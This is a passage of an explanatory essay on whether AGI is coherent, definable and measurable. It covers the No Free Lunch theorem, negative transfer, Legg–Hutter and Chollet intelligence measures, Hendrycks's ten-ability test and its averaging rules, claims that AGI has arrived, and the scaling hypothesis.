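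Much of this dispute is about the meaning of "general". Hassabis and LeCun both accept that computers beat humans at chess, that finite systems must specialise somewhat, and that humans can learn a very wide range of skills. Hassabis calls that range general and LeCun doesn't. They also largely agreed about the technology of the time. According to Fortune (2026), both said at Davos in January 2026 that existing language models were not a path to human-level intelligence.

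The dispute is partly about the meaning of words, but the rest is about whether a system that learns many things will keep losing to systems that concentrate on one. If it will, AGI could be possible and still be a poor thing to build. Goldfeder and colleagues think it will, and they base part of their case on a theorem.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Imagine a world with only three kinds of mushroom. Each kind is either edible or not, so there are 2³ = 8 possible worlds. A learner is told whether the first two kinds are edible and has to guess the third. One simple learner assumes that the third kind is like the second, with the following results.

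| Answers it has seen | Its guess for the third | If the third is really "yes" | If the third is really "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes, no | no | wrong | right |
| no, yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no, no | no | wrong | right |

It is right in four of the eight worlds, or 50%. A learner that always guesses the opposite of the second answer is right exactly when the first learner is wrong, so it also scores 50%. No other rule can do better, because whatever the first two answers are, exactly two worlds fit them, and the third mushroom's answer differs between those two.

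David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over all possible yes-or-no labelling problems, every learner labels 50% of unseen examples correctly. Even an infinitely fast computer would do no better, because when every possible labelling counts equally, the examples a learner has seen give no information about the rest.

Goldfeder and colleagues correctly conclude that no system could be good at every computable task. They then restate the point in terms of energy, saying that if a system divides a finite amount among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. But this is a separate argument, and it assumes that tasks have nothing in common, so that each needs its own share. Someone who has learned to read doesn't have to learn again for each new book.

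The theorem does not favour specialists either, because a specialist also averages 50% over all possible problems. A learner does better only if it suits the problems it actually meets, and an AGI would meet only the problems of one particular universe. AISafety.info, an introductory site about AI risk, makes the standard objection that the theorem holds only over all theoretically possible sequences.

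A slight change to the mushroom world shows how much the result depends on this assumption. Suppose mushrooms tend to resemble each other, so the all-edible and all-poisonous worlds have a 25% chance each, and the other six share the remaining 50% equally. The learner that copies the second answer is then right 67% of the time, and the learner that reverses it is right 33%.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems are like the second mushroom world. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a piece of data. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity, because one line of code prints them all. A million coin flips almost always need a program about as long as the list of results. Structure is rare. At most about one binary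 string in 500 has a description ten or more digits shorter than itself.

Goldblum and colleagues prove that when the labels in a large dataset are random, a model of limited size almost certainly can't predict them appreciably better than guessing. They then show that the labels in most of the real datasets they tried compress well. A model that predicts labels well can be used to compress them, because storing a label to which the model gave probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits. A label given a probability of 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits, while a coin flip, with a probability of 0.5, takes one bit.

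If different subjects share the same kind of structure, a learner designed for one of them should also work on others. To test this, the researchers took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, and turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column. They gave the pictures to a type of network designed to use the relations between neighbouring pixels in photographs. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures had no such relation, but the network still predicted the labels well.

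Language models also favoured simple patterns. The probability GPT-3 gave a number sequence fell exponentially as the formula behind it got longer, and larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random parameters were more likely to produce simple sequences than complicated ones.

Goldblum and colleagues also consider a system that only tests 100 million candidate models on 20,000 examples and chooses the best. They calculate that, with more than 99% probability, its estimate of the chosen model's accuracy would be off by less than 3.4 percentage points. So even if intelligence is a collection of specialised tools, one general procedure can pick the right tool for a problem.

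These small experiments don't prove that one learner can master everything humans do. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers, the type of network behind today's LLMs, do a limited amount of computation on each input, so they can't carry out some simple procedures. But the No Free Lunch theorem gives no reason to think AGI is impossible, because human brains are finite learners too.

The SAI paper makes a similar mistake about planning. It cites proofs that planning problems are intractable in the worst case, meaning that some of them require an impractical amount of computation. But people organise weddings and hospital rotas without having to solve every possible planning problem.

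### Does the proposed replacement pass the same tests?

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform tasks with "utility" that humans can't do. The proposed measure of SAI is how quickly it learns new tasks.

The emphasis on learning is sensible, because nobody can train a system in advance for every job that will come up. The authors acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's view, although they reject his use of humans as the yardstick. But their definition is no less ambitious than the ones they reject. It covers *any* task humans can do, including physical tasks, while AGI in the default sense covers almost all cognitive ones. Given time to learn, an SAI would become an AGI. Read literally, the definition is impossible to meet, since a careful ten-year-old can play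 perfect noughts and crosses and a machine can exceed that only in speed.

Feasibility also depends heavily on what counts as "utility". According to the No Free Lunch theorem, no learner, including a system that adapts, does better than any other when averaged over all possible tasks. SAI avoids this limit only because its definition excludes tasks with no utility. Yet the authors say they have not precisely defined utility. They mention economic value and societal agreement as candidates, and call the choice "largely orthogonal" to their arguments.

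The choice can decide which of two systems is closer to the goal. Suppose system A learns a new office task in 1 hour and a new manual task in 100 hours, while system B takes 20 hours to learn either. If the two kinds of task matter equally, A averages 50.5 hours and B is well ahead. If 90% of useful tasks are office tasks, A averages 10.9 hours and is ahead of B. The authors reject OpenAI's definition because checking it would take an ever-growing set of tasks. Checking SAI would take the same set of tasks, and would also require measuring how long a system takes to learn each one.

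SAI passes their test of consistency because they don't claim it is general. But it fits awkwardly with their slogan that one AI should not fold both our proteins and our laundry, since an SAI could learn to do either. The two ideas are compatible if SAI means a fast learner that produces separate specialists, much as a medical school trains surgeons and psychiatrists. That plan is coherent, but the learner would have to be about as broad as the AGI it replaces.

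Some evidence on learning speed already challenges LeCun's position. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports LeCun's view that current LLMs aren't intelligent, because intelligence shows when someone solves a new problem without prior training. The ARC-AGI-3 games are much simpler than most useful work, but they come close to testing this ability. With OpenAI's system for preserving its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra learned them quickly and was more efficient than the human baseline on nearly every level.

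### When one skill damages another

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a practical argument for specialists, based on *negative transfer*, in which training a model on one task makes it worse at another. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) lists the usual causes: the tasks are too different, one has far more data than the other, or they pull the same parameters in opposite directions.

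A model with a single adjustable number, *w*, illustrates the last of these. Suppose its error is (*w* − 1)² on task A and (*w* + 1)² on task B. If developers train it on A alone, *w* goes to 1 and the error on A disappears. If they train it on both tasks equally, *w* settles at 0 and the error on each is 1. A second adjustable number removes the conflict, as long as the model can distinguish the two tasks.

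The same thing happens in real language models. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) reports experiments on which kinds of exercise to include when adapting a model to a specialised body of text on a fixed budget. In the neuroscience experiments, one type of exercise cancelled most of the benefit of all the others on two of three reasoning tests. In some pairs of tasks, training on the first helped with the second, but training on the second made the model worse at the first. The pattern held across a 53-fold range of model sizes. When the goal was to do well on one test, a carefully chosen mixture of exercises beat training on all of them, which is good evidence for specialisation.

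There is also some evidence about the mechanism. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on one task harmed performance on another more when the two shared more internal components. To test whether this overlap caused the harm, the researchers froze the shared components and trained only the rest, and the result supported that explanation.

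If competition for parameters causes the harm, bigger models should suffer less of it, as the one-number example suggests. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) found this in toy models and in language-model pretraining. In a large network, common tasks interfere less with the traces of rare ones, so the network keeps those traces long enough to learn the rare tasks. However, *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found the reverse during reinforcement learning on maths problems. A model with 7 billion parameters suffered more interference than one with 1.5 billion. After training, it could do worse than the smaller model when both had many attempts at each problem.

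Frontier models can have hundreds of times as many parameters as either of those models, so neither result is strong evidence about them. More parameters may reduce the problem without eliminating it, and how developers train a model probably matters too.

Developers can also limit interference by sending each input to a small part of the network. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as an admission that specialisation works. They also write that an AI that handles both proteins and laundry won't match a protein specialist unless it develops specialised parts. With that exception, their claim is probably true, but it no longer counts against AGI. Human brains have specialised regions too, and one person can still learn both surgery and cooking.

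### Specialists and generalists in practice

Goldfeder and colleagues' best example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. DeepMind designed the network and its training for that one task, and AlphaFold was far more accurate than earlier methods. DeepMind's hurricane model is a more recent success. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, found that through early September 2026 its forecasts of storms' paths were better than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones, by up to 30% five days ahead.

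Both systems beat the best previous methods in their fields. But neither result came from a comparison with a general-purpose model that had the same data and a similar budget, so the results don't show that breadth would have made the systems worse, only that specialists can perform very well. Proteins and storms also suit specialists unusually well, because the useful data are molecular structures and atmospheric measurements, and ordinary text contains little information about either. Driving seems to be similar, and it still relies on purpose-built systems.

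In mathematics, by contrast, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in May 2026 that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, but the model found an infinite family of better ones. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or given special machinery to search through proof strategies. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also describes it as a language model trained for general reasoning.

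In November a mathematician working with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. If specialised systems always did better, both results should have come from systems built only for mathematics.

Gary Marcus doubts that results like these are strong evidence of generality. After OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results in October, he complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that the company had disclosed almost nothing about the model's design, training or failure rate. He wrote that it could be a real step towards AGI or a clever use of artificial training data and Lean, a program that checks proofs, "with no generality whatsoever". He is right that mathematics is unusually easy to practise, because a computer can check the answers, and success there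 doesn't guarantee success in management or medicine. But the claim that specialists win is about performance within a field, and general-purpose models have beaten everyone in mathematics.

LeCun had another reason to be unimpressed by the Riemann proof. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, took it as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*). This is a fair criticism of Wang's choice of word, but an odd one from LeCun, who co-wrote the SAI paper. On that paper's view, the AI that proves theorems should not also be the one that drives cars. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) describe such systems better in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They expect AI's abilities to stay jagged and argue against placing them on a single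 scale.

The Chinese company Moonshot came close to running a direct experiment on whether a skill needs its own training. Moonshot planned to let anyone download its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it removed material about cyberattacks from the training to limit misuse. The company then tested how well the model could exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these results:

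| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, with the hacking material removed | 81% |
| K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The full training raised the score by 57.2 points, and 47.7 of those points, about five-sixths, remained after the removal. Most of the improvement in hacking therefore seems to have come from training on other things. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the new model had far more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, across hundreds of kinds of task at once. Training on so many kinds of task would have been a bad way to improve at hacking if negative transfer were the dominant effect.

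InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed the material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning exercises. But Maier points out that K3.1 Pro starts from the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. The base had probably been trained on a good deal of text about hacking before Moonshot began filtering, so the later training may have taught the model to use what it had already learned. Exploiting a flaw in a program is also closely related to writing and repairing programs. The result is strong evidence that practice at one kind of computer work helps with another, but it doesn't show whether either would help with a task like laundry.

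## The argument that AGI can be defined and measured

The dispute over specialists and generalists is hard to settle without a way to measure how general a system is. Researchers have proposed several measures, from a mathematical formula to a test scored out of 100. LeCun and his co-authors reject most of the definitions behind them, but a flawed measure can still be good enough for judging whether someone has met a goal.

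### A formula for intelligence

The most ambitious attempt is the formula that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor, published in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them. In each round, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing, and the agent then chooses an action.

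In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head wins half the time. If they are biased, a good agent detects the bias and changes its guess.

The formula adds up an agent's performance across all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its intelligence.
- μ is an environment. The sum Σ covers every environment that a computer could simulate and that never pays out a total reward above 1.
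- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in binary digits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra digit.

Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 2, 4 and 10 digits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/16 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two scores 0.225. An agent that earns 0.5 in the simplest and a perfect 1 in the other two scores only about 0.19, although most people would call it more general.

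*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) generalizes this objection, arguing that almost all environments need programs longer than 100 digits, yet performance in them has almost no effect on the score. Uneven weighting is unavoidable, though, because equal positive weights for infinitely many environments would add up to infinity. The uneven weights also keep the No Free Lunch theorem from applying.

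Nobody can calculate the score exactly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains that no program can compute K for every environment, because that would require knowing which programs eventually stop.

A more damaging objection is that an environment's weight can depend heavily on the programming language, or "reference machine", in which the programs are written. A translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to another, so their lengths differ by at most a constant. That constant matters little when measuring how far data can be compressed, but in Legg and Hutter's formula a difference of 100 binary digits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

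In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the choice of language can make any routine a computer can follow, such as always pressing the left button, score arbitrarily close to the maximum. In a language chosen to favour that routine, a very short program describes a world that behaves normally while the agent presses left but gives no further reward once it does anything else. That world dominates the sum, so always pressing left is close to the best the agent can do. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, gets the highest possible score in the original language but can score arbitrarily close to the minimum in another. Leike and Hutter called the measure, which Hutter had co-invented, "entirely subjective".

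The languages in these proofs are contrived. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) offers a practical version of the measure and defends it by arguing that a simple, natural language gives sensible results. That is probably true when one agent is much better than another. But Leike and Hutter saw no agreed way to single out one language as natural, and two reasonable languages could rank two good agents differently. Still, the formula shows that the ability to achieve goals across environments is a consistent idea, and that it becomes a single quantity once someone chooses a language.

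### How quickly a system learns

Legg and Hutter also had to decide how long to give a slow learner to catch up. They imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, and another that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. The quick agent leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the explorer is ahead by 936 to about 900 after 1,000.

Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* gives a formula for learning efficiency. For a single task, its core is roughly:

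generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the final task goes beyond what the training examples alone would teach. Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new game with a difficulty of 0.8, and both start with priors of 0.1. If one needs 0.1 units of experience and the other needs 0.7, the first scores 0.8/(0.1 + 0.1) = 4 and the second scores 0.8/(0.1 + 0.7) = 1. The full measure averages these scores over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much we value each task.

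A system can't score well on this measure just by having practised more, as it can on an ordinary exam. But Chollet defines his quantities using Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly, and nobody knows how much of an LLM's training data is relevant to a given task. Researchers therefore have to use tests instead of the formula, and tests can go out of date quickly. In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that the two models scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the interactive games that GPT-6 Astra nearly solved in September.

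The test also counts only the actions a player takes during the games. Astra was trained on a vast amount of text beforehand, so it could be more efficient than humans by the test's count and much less efficient by Chollet's formula. Humans also start with an advantage, from evolution and childhood, and there is no agreed way to measure it on the same scale as Astra's training.

### From levels of AGI to marks out of 100

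Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, took a more practical approach in their 2023 paper *Levels of AGI*, which gives separate ratings for how many tasks a system can do and how well it does them. In Todd's summary of the scheme in *Do we already have AGI?*, a "competent" AGI matches the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, an "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a superintelligent one outperforms everyone. The tasks include thinking about one's own thinking, such as planning and self-evaluation.

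Comparing systems with *skilled* adults makes the standard meaningful. The average person doesn't speak Finnish, so a system needs little skill to translate it better than they can.

Todd wrote in early 2026 that even the updated version of the paper put current models only at "emerging", the level below competent. The best models were experts at coding tasks lasting several hours, but they were still worse than almost all humans at managing a project for more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

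The levels came without a test, so classifying a system takes judgement. A system that reaches the 95th percentile on 60% of tasks and the 20th on the rest is competent if "a wide range" means more than half of tasks, but not if it means nearly all. The human standard can also shift with the tools people use. A reader of Todd's post pointed out that an expert is far better at mathematics with pencil and paper than without, and better still with mathematical software.

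In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a much more specific test based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that draws on more than a century of factor analysis. The theory puts *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. The test covers ten abilities from the middle level, each worth 10 points.

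| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

An early version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models, so the published scores are well out of date.

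The test is less exact than it looks in the table. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks rather than supplying a fixed set of questions, and they expect graders to produce their own estimates. This makes the test harder to cheat on, since a developer can't train on a list of answers, but two careful graders could disagree about a system near the pass mark.

They could disagree about memory in particular. The test asks whether a model can, for example, summarise the ending of a novel draft it saw yesterday. A model could pass by keeping the whole draft in its input, or by saving notes and reading them back. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they fail on work that takes weeks. They are right to worry about cost and reliability, but people use diaries too, and an employer may not care where a memory is stored. The decision to count or exclude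 these workarounds partly determines whether Astra's improved handling of its earlier reasoning would earn any points here.

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) uses the test to make a forecast precise enough to check, which a forecast about "AGI" alone would not be. Khoja, who also worked on the test, gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

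### What counts as "almost all"

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 overall but zero for storing memories, which would mean it had a kind of amnesia. Whether such a system counts as able to do "almost all" of what people do depends on how the examiner combines the ten scores.

The arithmetic mean, the usual average, adds the ten scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of 1/score, penalizes low scores even more. Here is how the averages change for a system that scores 100 on nine abilities as its tenth score improves.

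| Score on the tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 63 | 9 |
| 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 |
| 50 | 95 | 93 | 91 |

If a system scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, memory, its arithmetic mean is 90 and its geometric mean is 0. Neither is a very sensible measure of its progress towards AGI. The arithmetic mean hardly changes when memory improves from hopeless to mediocre, while the geometric mean rises from 0 to 63 when the memory score goes from 0 to 1, an improvement nobody would notice.

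Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that strength in one ability should not make up for failure in another. The method raises each score to a power *p*, averages the results and then reverses the power. This gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1, the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. Fourati averages over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58 to 24 and GPT-4's from 27 to 7.

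These numbers depend on how the calculation handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, which should make its geometric mean zero, but Fourati reports 16% because the calculation replaces zero with one millionth. Replacing it with one thousandth would have given about 31%. The compromise score depends on the same arbitrary choice. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, which were between about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests aren't on the same scale.

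How strictly a definition of AGI should treat a missing ability depends on what the definition is for. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to remember new events after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on IQ tests but needed care for the rest of his life. An employer asking whether AI can replace an office manager should use a strict rule, since one missing ability can make a system unfit for the job. A scientist interested in reasoning can use a more lenient one.

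### Who chooses the tasks

The choice of weights matters as much as the averaging rule, and even equal weights involve judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues' test gives equal weight only to its ten broad headings, which themselves had to be chosen. Within those headings, the ability to plan is worth 1 point out of 100, the same as skill at moving a mouse pointer, though hardly anyone thinks the two are equally important.

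Human psychology doesn't determine which abilities a test of AGI should include or how much each should count. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the test leaves out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half the total weight to sensorimotor skill, so a machine with perfect reasoning and no body would score 50%. Aguilera Briones sensibly distinguishes the theory, which psychologists developed independently of AI, from the weights and pass marks, which AI researchers chose and should have to justify.

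Definitions based on economic value have the same problem. Suppose an economy consists of 100 hours of programming at $90 an hour and 300 hours of care work at $20. Programming accounts for $9,000 of the $15,000 in wages, or 60%, but only 25% of the hours. An AI that could do all of the programming and none of the care work would do "most economically valuable work" if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by hours. Neither measure includes unpaid work, such as a parent looking after a child at home.

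Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that such choices are unavoidable. "Intelligence", like "health", involves judgements about which abilities are desirable, so disagreements about AGI are often disagreements about what AI should be for. They object that the technical language of Legg and Hutter's "universal" measure obscures these judgements. They are right, and the reference-machine result supports them because it shows that a neutral set of weights can't be derived from mathematics alone.

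They go further and argue that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as the field's main goal. The term gives a false impression that everyone wants the same thing. It also encourages weak experiments, because a researcher who never says what "general" means can interpret almost any result as progress. They cite OpenAI's focus on economic value as an example of how money and fashion can make a goal popular without making it worthwhile. The promise of a general tool also lets developers put off deciding what the tool is for and how to test it. They recommend that the field pursue many specific goals and let a wider range of people choose them.

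This is a good argument against organising a whole field around one loosely defined word, but a weaker one against trying to build general systems. Researchers can't always specify in advance what a broad method will be good for, and the general-purpose models that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 were worth building even if nobody agrees on what to call them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that if the field needs a unifying goal, it could be "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is admirable but considerably harder to measure than AGI.

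A measure can be useful even if it depends on value judgements. Statisticians calculate inflation from a basket of goods, and they have to decide how much rent and bread should count. Two reasonable baskets give different rates, but people still know what inflation is and can tell 2% from 20%.

### Is AGI always relative to a set of tasks?

*The Relativity of AGI*, by Angshul Majumdar, puts the point about baskets in mathematical terms. It assumes that nobody can call a system an AGI without first specifying a set of tasks, how likely each task is to come up, a way of scoring performance, and limits on computing power, memory, practice, time and tools. The system's generality is its average score across the tasks, weighted by how likely each one is to come up. Stricter versions require the system to pass a threshold on, say, 95% of the tasks, weighted the same way.

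Majumdar's main result is that generality has no meaning without a specified mix of tasks. For example, a system that scores 95 on text tasks and 40 on video tasks would average 89.5 if text made up 90% of the mix, but 67.5 if it made up half. Majumdar concludes that claims of AGI without a specified mix are "not false but undefined".

This conclusion is nearly built into the paper's assumptions, since it defines AGI by average performance over a mix of tasks. A system that beat humans at *every* task on a list would do so whatever the mix. But Majumdar is right when the standard is "almost all" tasks. The default definition of AGI needs a list of tasks and a way to weight them to settle close cases.

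The paper also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can take AGI status away. If the rules allow failure on 5% of tasks, a system that fails on 4.9% could lose its status after a very slight shift, while a system that fails on 1% can lose it only if at least 4% of the mix changes. The more worrying case is a small change to every task, such as rewording all the questions, that makes the system fail the new versions. Experiments can test whether real models are that fragile, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions for this reason.

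Another result is that when a system has finite resources, learning some tasks can't help it with an unlimited range of others. This rules out a system that learns everything from a little practice, but the default definition of AGI doesn't require such a system.

Majumdar's final result is that no computer program can certify AGI without error. It draws on Rice's theorem that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. For example, a system might first run an unknown program and start behaving intelligently only if that program finishes. To decide whether the system is an AGI, a checker would have to determine whether that program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program.

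That rules out a perfect checker, but ordinary testing doesn't need one. If a system passes 300 tasks drawn at random from an agreed mix, examiners can be about 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of tasks in that mix, because a system with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A time limit also defeats the unknown-program trick, since a system that hasn't started by the deadline fails. Majumdar infers that plans for AI to improve itself are ill-posed if they rely on the AI certifying its own generality, but such plans could rely on good evidence instead, as human engineers do.

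### The claim that AGI has already arrived

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all then at the University of California San Diego, argued in Nature in February 2026 that current LLMs already have human-level general intelligence. They start from a familiar definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They think general intelligence has no precise threshold, but that we can recognise clear cases, such as humans.

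As Johnson reports for the university, they describe three levels of increasingly demanding evidence. The lowest includes passing a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by text. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The middle level includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think frontier models have reached the lower two levels, and that demanding the highest would be unfair because hardly any humans reach it. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

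The best argument from those who think AGI can be defined and measured compares machines with individual people. No single person can practise law, prove theorems and write good poetry in forty languages, so it is odd to deny that a machine is general because it falls short of the best specialist in each field. They also argue persuasively that a machine can make errors and still be generally intelligent, since people misremember things with great confidence and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

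In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Daniel Story found a problem with Chen and colleagues' definition. They defined general intelligence by what humans can do, but dismissed the objection that LLMs have no bodies as human-centred bias. Restricting the definition to non-physical tasks would answer Story, but it leaves a larger difficulty. Olympiad medals are evidence of ability in some very hard tasks, not in almost all tasks. At about the same time, Todd listed ordinary things that models did worse than almost everyone, such as learning from experience over longer periods. Chen and colleagues were right if these failures count as a small remainder, but not if they count as a large part of what people do all day. Their three levels don't address how much the failures should count.

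Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, objected on Daily Nous that performance can't define intelligence. In principle, an enormous table listing a good reply to every possible conversation could pass any typed test, and no one would call it intelligent. Such a table is physically impossible, because 27 symbols allow about 10¹⁴³¹ messages of 1,000 characters and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin replied that the size doesn't matter, because the example concerns what the word "intelligence" means. He may be right about the word, but AGI in the default sense is about what a system can do, so the table would qualify if anyone could build it.

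Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus also published a reply in Nature and expanded it in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that Chen and colleagues weaken the original idea of AGI, which required flexible and reliable performance in unfamiliar situations, and rely too heavily on tests that developers can train for. The second criticism is strong for olympiads, which have long archives of past questions.

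Their other argument, that similar behaviour can come from very different processes, is less convincing. They describe an experiment in which LLMs and people rated the reliability of news sources. The models often gave the same ratings as people, but stayed confident when the evidence was weak, whereas people hesitated. This overconfidence is a real flaw, but it is a flaw in behaviour, and the researchers found it by testing behaviour more carefully. They also played down the mathematical problems AI had solved as mostly quick recombination of known techniques. That was a fair description of many early results, but it does not fit the proof of the Riemann hypothesis nine months later.

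*Turing cycles* (2026) suggests that whether AI has reached human-level intelligence is a flawed question, because such intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. That was a reasonable description of the models of February 2026, which were general by any standard used before about 2020 but did not meet the standard of outperforming humans at almost all cognitive tasks.

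### Clear from afar, vague close up

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving pointed out in June 2026 that a target can be clear from a distance and vague up close. A pilot flying from Edinburgh to London doesn't need to know exactly where London ends, but an official sending out London's tax bills does.

In Hendrycks and colleagues' scores, GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. In 2023 it was also clear what counted as progress toward AGI and that nobody had achieved it yet. Weights and averaging rules become important when a system is far better than people at some things and worse at others, as the best models are now.

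The vagueness therefore matters little when a laboratory is deciding what to work on next, but it makes AGI a bad trigger for a law or contract. Todd recommends naming the ability that matters instead, such as automating AI research or doing most remote work at no more than the cost of a skilled human. A system could reach either milestone and still fail some tasks that everyone expects AGI to do.

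## The argument that scaling is enough

Someone can accept that AGI is a clear enough goal and still doubt that today's methods lead there. Supporters of scaling think researchers already have the basic method and mostly need to apply it with more computation. The pseudonymous writer Gwern made this case in *The Scaling Hypothesis* after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network. Its performance kept improving with the extra size, though many people had expected little benefit, and it gained abilities that GPT-2 had lacked, such as unscrambling words and doing three-digit arithmetic.

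Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had drawn a similar lesson from the history of AI in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Researchers kept building human knowledge into their programs, such as chess strategy or the structure of speech sounds. This helped at first, but general methods that made better use of computation eventually overtook these programs. For example, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied mainly on massive search. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers' insight into their subject had mattered so little.

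The history supports favoring general methods over hand-built knowledge, but it doesn't show that any particular general method will reach AGI. Researchers have also used a lot of computation to evolve programs by random mutation. That method is about as general as a method can be, but it has achieved much less.

Before GPT-3, many experts thought it absurd that scaling could be enough. Aaronson associated the idea with the futurist Ray Kurzweil and thought it one of the stupidest theses he had ever heard. He used to explain that computing cycles "aren't just magical pixie dust" and that someone would have to work out what to do with them, which might take centuries. *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) quotes him admitting that he "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution".

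### A law about loss

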